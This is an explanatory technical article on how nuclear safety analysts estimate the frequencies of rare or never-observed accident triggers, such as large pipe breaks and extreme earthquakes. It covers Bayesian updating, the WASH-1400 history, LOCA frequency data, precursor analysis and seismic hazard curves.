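# Estimating the frequency of nuclear accident triggers that have never been observed

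## Initiating events, their frequencies, and why some have never been observed

A nuclear accident starts with a disturbance, such as a broken pipe, a lost connection to the electricity grid, or an earthquake. Engineers call the disturbance an initiating event if it would lead to an accident unless safety systems responded. A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), known in the United States as a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), calculates how often a plant would suffer each kind of accident. The calculation requires a yearly frequency for every initiating event it covers. Analysts can count the events that happen several times a year, but they also have to estimate frequencies for some that have never happened at any reactor.

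The list of initiating events for a real plant is long. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the EPR, a large European reactor design, has separate groups for breaks in the cooling circuit, ruptured steam-generator tubes, loss of grid power and loss of the systems that carry heat away, among others. Earthquakes and floods come from outside the plant and can disable several defences at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

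### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

In a large loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), for example, one of the big pipes that carry cooling water through the reactor breaks. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which will melt without water. Emergency pumps therefore start and inject more water. The owner faces an expensive repair even if the pumps work, and the core is damaged if they fail.

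An analyst draws this as an event tree, which starts with the broken pipe and forks at each safety system into one branch for success and one for failure. Every path ends in either a safe plant or a damaged core. The probability at each fork usually comes from a fault tree. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) explain in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that a fault tree applies the same logic backwards in time. It starts from a failure, such as the pumps delivering no water, and works back to its possible causes, such as a stuck valve, a dead power supply or a valve that somebody forgot to reopen after a test.

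The frequency of an accident sequence is then a product:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the safety systems fail, given that event

Suppose, for illustration, that a large pipe break happens once in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. Core damage by this route would happen once in 10 million reactor-years. If the pipe-break frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, the core damage frequency will be too, however carefully engineers have studied the pumps.

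The calculation is more reliable when the initiating event is common. Lewis's panel describes an estimate by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of how often reactors fail to shut down when they should. In 659 reactor-years, the staff counted one inoperable shutdown system, found during a test in Germany, which gives a rate of about 1.5 failures per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go undetected for two weeks on average, so the system would be out of action about 0.006% of the time. A reactor had about six disturbances a year serious enough to need the system. Multiplying these two figures gives about one failure to shut down on demand every 3,000 years for each reactor. The failure rate is open to question because it is based on a single case, but the figure of six disturbances a year came from experience.

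For earthquakes and floods, analysts have to calculate this product for each level of severity and add the results, because the chance that the safety systems fail depends on how severe the event is. In an invented example, moderate shaking occurs at a site once in 1,000 years and defeats the safety systems one time in 10,000. Strong shaking occurs once in 10,000 years and defeats them one time in 100. Extreme shaking occurs once in 100,000 years and defeats them half the time. The three levels contribute 0.1, 1 and 5 failures per million years. More than four-fifths of the risk comes from extreme shaking, which nobody at the site has seen or is likely to see, so analysts have to include events more severe than any on record.

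### The vocabulary of rare events

The exceedance frequency of a level of shaking or water is how many times a year an analyst expects the site to experience more than that level. Its reciprocal is the return period, so an exceedance frequency of one in 10,000 a year means a return period of 10,000 years. A site's hazard curve is the graph of exceedance frequency against level. If the sea at a site rises more than three metres above its normal level once a century on average, more than four metres once in 1,000 years and more than five metres once in 10,000 years, those are three points on its curve. The design basis is the most severe event that the rules require the plant to withstand. It is usually a point on the hazard curve, which also includes more severe events.

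The term "return period" is misleading because it suggests that events occur at regular intervals. A 10,000-year flood can happen next year, or twice in one century. The probability of avoiding one is 0.9999 in any single year and 0.9999^60, or 99.4%, over 60 years, so a plant that operates for 60 years has about a 0.6% chance of experiencing one. If the true frequency were one in a million per year, the probability of 60 years without such a flood would be 99.994%. Because this outcome is almost equally likely at either frequency, it provides almost no evidence about which one is right.

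These estimates involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory variability is randomness that analysts treat as irreducible in their model. For example, two earthquakes of the same size, at the same distance, shake the ground differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which of two models of a fault is correct, and more research could in principle reduce it. In a hazard study, aleatory variability affects the shape of each hazard curve, while epistemic uncertainty produces a family of curves, one for each set of assumptions that the analysts think defensible.

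### What operating experience can and cannot reach

The initiating events that give analysts trouble have frequencies between about one in 10,000 and one in a million a year. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors to draw on, plus about 2,000 from naval reactors, whose relevance they doubted. In July 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 417 operating reactors, whose ages add up to about 13,900 years. Closed reactors add several thousand more, so 20,000 reactor-years is a reasonable round figure for the world.

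| Frequency of the event | Chance of it in 60 years at one plant | Average number in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of at least one in 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.6% | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.06% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in a million a year | 0.006% | 0.02 | 2% |

If no reactor has ever had the event, the frequency at the top of the table, one in 10,000, starts to look too high. The lack of examples is much less informative about the frequency at the bottom, because at that rate there is only a 2% chance that the event would have happened even once in the whole history of nuclear power.

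The two right-hand columns also assume that the experience of all reactors can be pooled. This is reasonable for pipe breaks. Reactors of the same general type use similar steels, welds and inspection routines, and their pipes carry water at similar temperatures and pressures, so a year without a break in Ohio is some evidence about a plant in Korea. But the similarity has limits. Lewis and colleagues objected that an earlier study extended its detailed analysis of two American reactors to 98 others without estimating the uncertainty this added. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten, and many of the other reactors did not have it.

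Even the pooled record contains no complete break of a main coolant pipe, so engineers have used physical models to estimate the probability of one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Probability of pipe failure in the reactor coolant loops of Westinghouse PWR Plants* considers breaks caused by a crack growing at a weld and breaks caused by an earthquake that makes the supports of a heavy component fail. For crack growth, a simulation at the laboratory gave a probability on the order of 10⁻¹², which is too small for any operating record to test directly. The same simulation found leaks to be several orders of magnitude more likely than complete breaks, and plants do experience leaks and can count them.

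Pooling data across sites gives poor estimates of flood and earthquake frequencies because the hazard varies so much from site to site. If nine of ten sites flood once in a million years and the tenth, on an exposed estuary, floods once in 1,000 years, the average is about once in 10,000 years. That is a hundred times too high for the nine and ten times too low for the tenth. Collecting more reactor-years would make the average more precise but no more accurate for any individual site. The data also contain fewer independent observations than the number of reactors suggests, because four reactors side by side on one coast are exposed to the same storm. Analysts therefore have to estimate a plant's flood frequency from what is known about its own stretch of water, and its earthquake frequency from the faults and past earthquakes in its region.

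### How WASH-1400 filled the gaps

Analysts met this problem as soon as they attempted a complete PSA. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate probabilities for countless chains of component failures and add them up. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975, report number WASH-1400). The study had to rely on expert judgment, and Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, call it the first to do so extensively.

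Its appendix of component failure rates, the NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), shows how the analysts used judgment. They plotted rates from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants, and drew a range that covered about 90% of the points, using their own experience to decide how much weight to give each source. They rounded the ends of the range to the nearest half power of ten. The nuclear averages were based on only 303 failures at 17 plants, all from 1972. The team acknowledged that the results were rough and argued that a risk assessment, unlike ordinary reliability work, needs to be right only to within about a factor of ten.

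In July 1977 the NRC set up a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and the panel reported in September 1978. The panel accepted the use of judgment in principle. It pointed to horse races, where the starting odds are purely opinion but match the results remarkably well over the long run. It also noted that Rasmussen's team had guessed the probabilities of individual steps leading to a core melt, not the probability of the melt itself, and that for many of these steps the people guessing knew that type of event well. The panel worried about guesses made with no experience at all, such as those about the failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the core.

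Bettors at a racetrack learn the result within minutes and can correct themselves, so the comparison is weakest for events that have never been observed, where WASH-1400 needed it most. The panel criticised how Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred disables all three, it is one in a million. The team took these as its lower and upper bounds and used their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher, and the team had no data to justify choosing one kind of average over the other. The panel wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and would have preferred the team to publish usable bounds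 and no single number.

WASH-1400 also used the square-root method in its earthquake analysis. It reasoned that at least two safety systems would have to fail together, and concluded that earthquakes add little to the risk. But an earthquake shakes the entire plant at once and can break unrelated systems in the same few seconds. The analysis also left out a factor for the number of pairs of systems that could fail. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the conclusion, and they cite other calculations in which earthquakes might add substantially to the risk.

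The panel could not say whether the overall core-melt probability was too high or too low, but it was sure that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below what experience alone could demonstrate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, an industry analysis, argues instead that the numbers were most likely quite pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

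The NRC agreed with the panel. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the overall risk figure unreliable, but supported wider use of the method where the data were adequate. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and operator errors led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 had identified small LOCAs and human error as important contributors to risk, and its reputation recovered after the accident.

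Lewis and colleagues' caution about judgment without experience has some later support. In *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, Mosleh and Feldman (2016) compared experts' estimates with the true values once they were known. About 20% of the probability and frequency estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 8% of the estimates of physical quantities such as masses and times. For the rarest events in the data, with true values around one in 100,000, the chance of an error that large was nearly 60%, and the experts guessed too high more often than too low. The probability estimates came from only nine subject areas, so the percentages are rough.

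### What an analyst can draw on

For an event that no plant has experienced, the analyst still has several kinds of evidence:

- The operating records of the plant and of similar plants put a ceiling on the frequency even when they contain no events, and analysts combine them with other knowledge by Bayesian updating.
- Other industries have run comparable pipes, pumps and valves for far longer, though seldom under the conditions of a reactor accident.
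- Smaller events of the same kind, such as leaks, minor earthquakes and ordinary storm surges, are common enough to count and give a trend to extrapolate.
- Instruments and written chronicles cover the natural hazards of a region for decades or centuries, depending on the place.
- The paleo-record, meaning geological traces of events older than either, can stretch that to thousands of years.
- Physical models calculate how a crack grows or how a wave runs up a shore, and physical limits can rule out some of the most extreme results.
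- Experts can judge how far to trust each of the others, in the United States often under the formal rules of the SSHAC process for hazard studies.

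## Estimating a frequency from zero or few events

Suppose a group of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years without a particular kind of pipe break. Dividing events by years gives a frequency of zero. That is useless in a PSA, because multiplying by it would give any accident that starts with the break a frequency of zero too. The analyst needs a method that estimates a positive frequency from a record with no events and gives the uncertainty in that estimate.

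The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant frequency, λ. In T reactor-years the average number of events is λT, and the probability of having none is e^(−λT). The probability of having no events in 1,000 reactor-years is 37% if the frequency is one per 1,000 reactor-years, and 5% if it is three per 1,000. When no events have been observed, setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 and solving for λ gives the classical 95% upper bound, which is almost exactly 3/T. At any higher frequency, the probability of having no events would be less than 5%. A PSA needs a central estimate and a distribution around it as well as an upper bound.

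### Updating a prior

Bayesian updating provides both. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for λ, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data at each value of λ, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. For Poisson events the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

Its mean is α/β. The probability of n events in T reactor-years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT), so the product is proportional to

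λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + T in place of β. Therefore

mean after the update = (α + n) / (β + T)

The prior acts like an earlier record of α events in β reactor-years, added to the real one. If no events occur in T reactor-years of real operation, the mean falls from α/β to α/(β + T), a reduction by the factor β/(β + T). Event-free years therefore lower the estimate a lot when T is large compared with β, and hardly at all when T is small.

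An analyst who has no earlier information can use the Jeffreys prior, which sets α to 0.5 and β to zero, as if half an event had been observed in zero operating time. The value 0.5 comes from assuming a flat distribution for √λ. This scale is used because a given amount of operating experience determines √λ about equally well at any value, whereas it determines λ more precisely when λ is low. Converting the flat distribution back to λ gives a distribution proportional to 1/√λ, which is the gamma formula with α = 0.5.

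For an empty record the results are as follows.

| Method | Mean | 95% upper bound | Upper bound after 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | none | 3.0/T | 3.0 in 1,000 a year |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/T | 1.9/T | 1.9 in 1,000 a year |
| Flat prior for λ (α = 1, β = 0) | 1/T | 3.0/T | 3.0 in 1,000 a year |

The flat prior reproduces the classical bound, so the gap between 1.9/T and 3/T comes entirely from the extra weight the Jeffreys prior puts on low frequencies. The means differ by a factor of two for the same reason. With no events, the mean is α/T, where T is the plants' operating time and α depends on the analyst's choice of prior.

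Risk analysts use the Jeffreys result routinely. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory maintains average frequencies for the NRC's risk models, and *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives a set based on data through 2020. US boiling-water reactors had no break of an inch or more in the pipes that return water to the reactor in 989 reactor-years. The published mean is 5.05 × 10⁻⁴ a year and the 95th percentile is 1.94 × 10⁻³, which are 0.5/T and 1.9/T with T = 989.

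This method cannot produce estimates close to the lowest frequencies in a PSA. Reactors would have to accumulate 500,000 reactor-years without the event to bring the Jeffreys mean down to one in a million per year, which is about 25 times the world's total operating experience so far.

### Priors that contain some information

Analysts often have a mean frequency, for example from an older study, but no credible range around it. A constrained noninformative prior keeps the mean and is otherwise as vague as possible. For an event frequency, it is a gamma distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 divided by the known mean. If the older study's mean was one in 10,000 a year, β is 5,000 reactor-years. A further 1,000 reactor-years without an event lower the mean to 0.83 in 10,000, while a single event in that time raises it to 2.5 in 10,000. A confident prior with the same original mean, say α =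 10 and β = 100,000, would rise only to 1.09 in 10,000 after the same event. The vague prior is safer when nobody can justify the confident one, because new data change the estimate faster if the old mean was wrong.

Hierarchical priors account for differences between plants. Each plant has its own frequency, and the analyst treats these frequencies as draws from a population distribution estimated from all the plants' records. Suppose this distribution is a gamma with α = 2 and β = 20 years, so that the average plant has one event in ten years. A plant with no events in ten years then gets an estimate of 2/30, or 0.067 a year. A plant with three events in the same period gets 5/30, or 0.17 a year, instead of the 0.3 calculated from its own record alone. The method suits events that several plants have had. If no plant has had any, the records contain no information about how plants differ,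 and analysts usually use one frequency for the whole industry.

### Small pipe breaks at US reactors

Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, applied these methods to small LOCAs, which are breaks equivalent to a hole between half an inch and one or two inches across. The United States has two types of commercial reactor. In a boiling-water reactor, the water around the fuel turns to steam and drives the turbine. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps that water liquid, and it heats a second circuit. From 1988 to 2007 the database that Eide and colleagues used contained no small LOCA at either type. They counted only the time when reactors were actually running:

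- Boiling-water reactors: 0.5 / 574.5 = 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one in about 1,150 years.
- Pressurized-water reactors: 0.5 / 1,179 = 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one in about 2,360 years.

The second figure is half the first only because the country has twice as much experience with pressurized-water reactors. Neither type had a break, so the difference is not evidence that one is safer.

Whether the count is zero is open to dispute. In 1991 a pressurized-water reactor leaked for almost 16 hours, at an average of about 80 gallons a minute and briefly at about 130. The threshold for a small LOCA is 100 gallons a minute. The database classed the leak as a very small LOCA because the normal pump kept up with it and no emergency signal went off. An expert study of LOCA frequencies, which the NRC published in 2008, cautiously counted it as a small LOCA. Counting it raises the estimate for pressurized-water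 reactors to 1.5 / 1,179, or 1.27 × 10⁻³ a year, three times the estimate with zero events.

The first event always triples a Jeffreys mean, because it raises the numerator from 0.5 to 1.5. It raises the low end of the distribution far more, because an extremely low frequency is compatible with an empty record but not with even one event. Over 1,179 reactor-years, the 5th percentile is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year with no events and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with one, nearly 90 times higher.

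Eide and colleagues did not use the Jeffreys figures as they stood. For boiling-water reactors they thought 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ might be too high, and took a lower figure derived from the expert study. For pressurized-water reactors the experts' mean was 1.96 × 10⁻³, well above what the record suggested, because the experts were worried about a form of cracking that was just emerging. Here Eide and colleagues used the experts' figures as a prior, with α = 0.382 and β = 195.2 reactor-years. The experts had given their estimates in 2003 and early 2004 and already knew the earlier record, so including it in the update would have counted the same evidence twice. Eide and colleagues therefore added only the years 2004 to 2007, which had no events in 252.1 reactor-years:

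0.382 / (195.2 + 252.1) = 8.54 × 10⁻⁴ a year

### When more data help

Ma and colleagues repeated this kind of update for LOCAs of all sizes, using the record from 2003 to 2020, which contained no LOCAs.

| Reactor and break | Prior mean, per year | β, reactor-years | Event-free reactor-years added | New mean, per year | New mean as share of old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water, small | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 200 | 1,097 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% |
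| Pressurized-water, medium | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,200 | 1,097 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 52% |
| Pressurized-water, large | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 | 1,097 | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% |
| Boiling-water, small | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 667 | 574 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 54% |
| Boiling-water, medium | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,000 | 574 | 8.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 87% |
| Boiling-water, large | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 | 574 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 98% |

The same 1,097 reactor-years cut the small-LOCA estimate by more than a factor of six but barely changed the large-LOCA estimate, which is still practically the experts' figure. At the prior mean rates, about two small LOCAs would have been expected in that time but only 0.007 large ones, so the absence of small LOCAs was much more informative. Pressurized-water reactors in the United States add about 61 reactor-years a year, and at that pace it would take about 800 years without a large LOCA to halve the large-LOCA estimate.

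The estimate is also extremely uncertain. The large-LOCA distribution for pressurized-water reactors runs from 6.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year at the 5th percentile to 2.69 × 10⁻⁵ at the 95th, a ratio of about 43,000. The median is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the mean, because the mean depends heavily on the high end. More event-free years will lower the whole distribution but will not narrow this range in relative terms. The ratio between two percentiles of a gamma distribution depends only on α, and an empty record leaves α unchanged.

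Part of the width of the uncertainty range comes from the choice of formula. When Eide and colleagues converted the experts' figures into gamma distributions, they matched the mean and the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, so the formula determined the 5th percentile. For breaks of more than seven inches at pressurized-water reactors, the experts' combined range ran from 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a ratio of about 440. The gamma distribution for breaks of more than six inches has a ratio of 50,000, mostly because its lower end is much lower. A figure like 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is therefore a result of the formula and not an expert's estimate. The mean and upper percentiles are better supported and have more effect on the calculated risk.

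As of April 2024, the latest Idaho figures used data through 2020, and the next set, with data through 2025, was due around 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*. If the five added years contain no break, they will barely change the large-LOCA mean.

Computers can accumulate simulated experience much faster. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, simulated the weld that joins a main coolant pipe to the reactor vessel in a pressurized-water reactor. In their model, a crack starts in 0.34% of such welds over 80 years, so the 5,000 cases they ran with a crack represent about 1.5 million welds. None led to a LOCA when the model allowed for leak detection. Applying the 3/T rule with the number of welds in place of T gives an upper bound of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per weld, or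 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year when spread over 25 years.

More runs would lower the bound further, but the bound applies to the model, and real welds may behave differently. The researchers also ran the model with the stresses estimated for a weld that cracked and leaked in 2000 at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Again no simulated weld caused a LOCA, but the bound was five times higher because cracks start more often under those stresses, so 5,000 cracked welds represent a smaller total number of welds.

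### Testing the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the frequency is constant, that the plants are similar enough to pool, and that the record is complete. Stress corrosion cracking, the slow growth of cracks in metal under tension and in contact with corrosive water, challenges the first assumption. A crack can take many years to start, so a young fleet of reactors may have a perfect record while the danger grows. The experts who gave high estimates for small LOCAs were considering this. Eide and colleagues therefore suggested that the experts' original figures, without the update, might suit plants with hotter components or more susceptible metal.

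Sallaberry and colleagues counted cracks and leaks that required repair in US reactor pipes more than six inches across. Boiling-water reactors had 648 between 1970 and 2004, or about 0.67 per reactor-year. At a constant rate, they would have had about 450 more from 2005 to mid-2024, but they had 28. Operators had changed the water chemistry, replaced steels, reinforced welds and relieved the stresses in them. An analyst who relied on the older record would have overestimated the later rate sixteenfold.

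At pressurized-water reactors the count rose instead, from two in the first period to eight in the second, although the second was shorter. If the rate had been constant, there would have been only about a 2% chance of so large a share, or a larger one, falling in the later period. More thorough inspections may explain some of the increase, but the low count over the long period before 2005 was still a poor guide to what inspectors found afterwards.

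The case for pooling plants is mixed. Ma and colleagues list ten steam-line breaks outside the containment building at pressurized-water reactors, each at a different one of 78 plants. If all the plants had the same break frequency and had run for equally long, the chance of no plant having more than one break would be about 55%, so these data are no reason to treat the plants separately. Ruptures of steam-generator tubes, the thin tubes that carry heat to the second circuit, look less evenly spread. Sallaberry and colleagues list 15 worldwide since 1975, and two plants, Prairie Island-1 and North Anna-1, appear twice, though that could be chance.

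Welds differ even within one plant. Among the events that Sallaberry and colleagues reviewed, stress corrosion cracking appeared 16 times in the pipes that carry hot water out of the reactor and once in the cooler return pipes. A fleet average can hide a difference like this, just as an average over many sites hides differences in flood hazard.

If operators report only half of all events, 1,000 reactor-years with no reports count as only 500, and the upper bound doubles. Nobody is likely to overlook a large pipe break, so underreporting matters most for smaller events, which are also harder to classify. The tube ruptures allow a partial check. Ma and colleagues count three US ruptures with leaks of at least 100 gallons a minute between 1988 and 2020, and Sallaberry and colleagues' report also lists three for that period.

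The estimate for pipe leaks depends more on which data the analyst uses. Ma and colleagues found no small or larger LOCA in the US data. Sallaberry and colleagues used an international database that covers US and foreign reactors from 1970 to 2024. It lists 24 failures of reactor coolant piping with leaks of at least 100 gallons a minute, all in pipes of six inches or less, so an analyst who included it would no longer be working with zero events. The two sources differ in their countries, years and definitions, so they do not necessarily conflict.

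### Learning from near misses

Cracks and minor leaks are far more common than breaks, and precursor analysis uses them to estimate the frequency of the breaks. A precursor is an event that could have developed into an accident but did not. The analyst splits the unknown frequency in two:

accident frequency = frequency of precursors × probability that a precursor becomes an accident

The method also works for whole accident sequences. For example, if plants lose grid power and one emergency generator at the same time 20 times in 1,000 reactor-years, and the remaining equipment would fail to protect the core in one such case in 1,000, the frequency of core damage by this route is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, even though no core has been damaged. The first factor, 0.02 per reactor-year, comes from counting events, and the second, 0.001, comes from the plant's event trees and fault trees.

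Sallaberry and colleagues reconstructed an earlier calculation for the hot-water pipes of a pressurized-water reactor. In that calculation, a precursor occurs about once in 2,900 years. About one precursor in 600 would become a leak of more than 100 gallons a minute, which gives a frequency of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year. About one in 310,000 would become a break 31.5 inches across, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

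They then updated the precursor rates, using constrained noninformative priors built from the 1970–2004 record and the cracks and leaks found since. The estimated frequencies of breaks of about seven inches or more were at least ten times lower than in the expert study, which the researchers attribute to the repairs, better materials and closer inspections. By using precursors, they were able to revise the estimate with two decades of experience, while Ma and colleagues' update had barely changed it.

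The improvement depends on the second factor staying the same. Sallaberry and colleagues calculated that factor by dividing the experts' LOCA frequencies from the earlier study by the precursor rates known at the time, and assumed that the result still held. If the repairs mainly eliminated mild cracks, the remaining cracks could be more dangerous on average, and the true reduction would be smaller.

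Experience provides only a rough check on this factor. The international database has 1,422 precursors in pipes more than six inches across, and none of these pipes has leaked 100 gallons a minute or more. The same rule, 3 divided by the number of trials, puts the probability that a precursor becomes such a leak below about 0.2%, if the precursors are comparable and the reports are complete. The calculation for a 31.5-inch break uses a probability more than 600 times smaller than this limit, which has to come from fracture models and expert judgment.

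## Calculating how often strong shaking will occur at a site

Analysts estimate how often strong shaking will occur at a plant by combining a model of the region's earthquakes with a model of the shaking each one would cause at the site. This method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), produces the site's hazard curve.

Designers of older plants picked a single earthquake to design for. For a known fault, they could take the largest one they thought credible. Choosing one for the area around the plant was harder, according to Gulerce (2025), in *Seismic Hazards in Site Evaluation for Nuclear Installations*, a set of IAEA training slides. If nobody has mapped a fault there, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake could in principle start directly under the reactor. Designers thought that unreasonably severe and negotiated a milder earthquake with the regulator, such as magnitude 6 at 10 km, with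 no clear basis for choosing one compromise over another. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) avoids the choice by including every possible earthquake and weighting each by how often it is expected to occur.

### From earthquakes to shaking

The analyst first lists the earthquake sources near the site. Some are mapped faults. Where individual faults are unknown, as in much of the eastern United States, the source is an area in which an earthquake can start anywhere.

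Each source needs a frequency for every size of earthquake. The usual model is the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of earthquakes a year above magnitude m, a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets the proportion of small earthquakes to large ones. Since b is usually about 1, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. Analysts can therefore count small earthquakes and extrapolate to large ones that are missing from the record. Some seismologists think that certain faults don't follow this pattern and instead repeatedly produce large earthquakes of similar size. A PSHA can use that model instead.

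The Gutenberg-Richter law has no upper limit, but a fault of limited size can only produce earthquakes of limited size, so the analyst sets a maximum magnitude. The record of past earthquakes is a poor guide to this maximum because large earthquakes are rare. *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) gives an example with a b-value of 1 and a maximum magnitude of 8, in which about 90% of the earthquakes above magnitude 5 are smaller than 6 and fewer than 1% reach 7. According to the IAEA's guide, the largest earthquake observed is usually an underestimate of the maximum. Gulerce lists three alternatives: adding half a unit or a whole unit to the largest observed magnitude, combining the local record statistically with records from similar regions elsewhere, or calculating the maximum from the area of fault that could break.

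The share of earthquakes that start at each distance from a plant can be calculated from geometry. If earthquakes are equally likely anywhere within 100 km of the plant, only 1% of them start within 10 km, because the smaller circle has 1% of the area.

A ground-motion model then gives the range of shaking to expect from an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. Engineers often measure shaking by its peak acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Baker's examples use a formula from 1979 that is obsolete but short:

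ln(median acceleration) = −0.152 + 0.859M − 1.803 ln(R + 25)

M is the magnitude and R the distance in kilometres. Half of all earthquakes with a given magnitude and distance produce stronger shaking than the median. The scatter has a standard deviation of 0.57 in the natural logarithm, so about one in six produces more than 1.8 times the median. Modern models use far more elaborate formulas fitted to thousands of recordings, and the scatter is still large. During the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded from 0.15 g to more than 1 g on a related measure of shaking. Baker attributes the scatter to describing a complicated rupture only by its magnitude and a complicated path through the earth only by its length, and doubts that it can be reduced much.

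### The hazard integral

The exceedance frequency of an acceleration x combines all of these inputs:

λ(A > x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(A > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dm dr

- νᵢ is the number of earthquakes a year from source i, counting only those large enough to matter to engineers.
- fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r) are the probability densities of their magnitudes and distances, which this version of the formula treats as independent.
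- P(A > x | m, r) is the probability that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r produces more than x at the site. It comes from the ground-motion model.
- The double integral averages that probability over all magnitudes and distances, and Σᵢ adds up the sources.

Suppose a plant has one source, a fault 20 km away that produces a magnitude 6 earthquake once in 100 years and a magnitude 7 once in 1,000 years. The integral reduces to two terms. By the 1979 formula, the median acceleration at the plant is 0.155 g for magnitude 6 and 0.367 g for magnitude 7. An acceleration of 0.5 g is 2.05 standard deviations above the median for magnitude 6, which has a probability of 2.02%, and 0.54 standard deviations above it for magnitude 7, which has a probability of 29.4%. The exceedance frequency of 0.5 g is therefore

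0.01 × 0.0202 + 0.001 × 0.294 = 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year

or about once in 2,000 years. Without scatter it would be zero, because neither median reaches 0.5 g. Repeating the calculation at other levels gives the hazard curve.

| Acceleration | Exceedances a year from magnitude 6 | Exceedances a year from magnitude 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.5 g | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
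| 1 g | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 g | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The more frequent magnitude 6 earthquakes cause most of the shaking above 0.2 g but almost none above 2 g. Baker finds that this pattern is typical of real sites. Because the scatter has no upper limit, the formula would also give a frequency for shaking of 10 g or 100 g. This can produce absurd results at very low frequencies.

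### Mean and median hazard

The example assumes that the fault can produce a magnitude 7 earthquake. If experts disagree about that, the analyst can use a logic tree, a set of alternative models with a weight on each. Say the experts give a weight of 0.8 to an optimistic branch, in which magnitude 6 is the maximum, and 0.2 to a pessimistic branch, in which the fault produces both sizes as above. Each branch has its own hazard curve. The mean curve is their weighted average, so at 1 g it is

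0.8 × 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.2 × 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year

The median is the value with half the weight on either side. The optimistic branch has 80% of the weight here, so the median curve is that branch's curve.

| Acceleration | Median, per year | Mean, per year | Mean divided by median | Share of mean from pessimistic branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.05 | 24% |
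| 0.5 g | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 | 38% |
| 1 g | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 67% |
| 2 g | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 | 91% |

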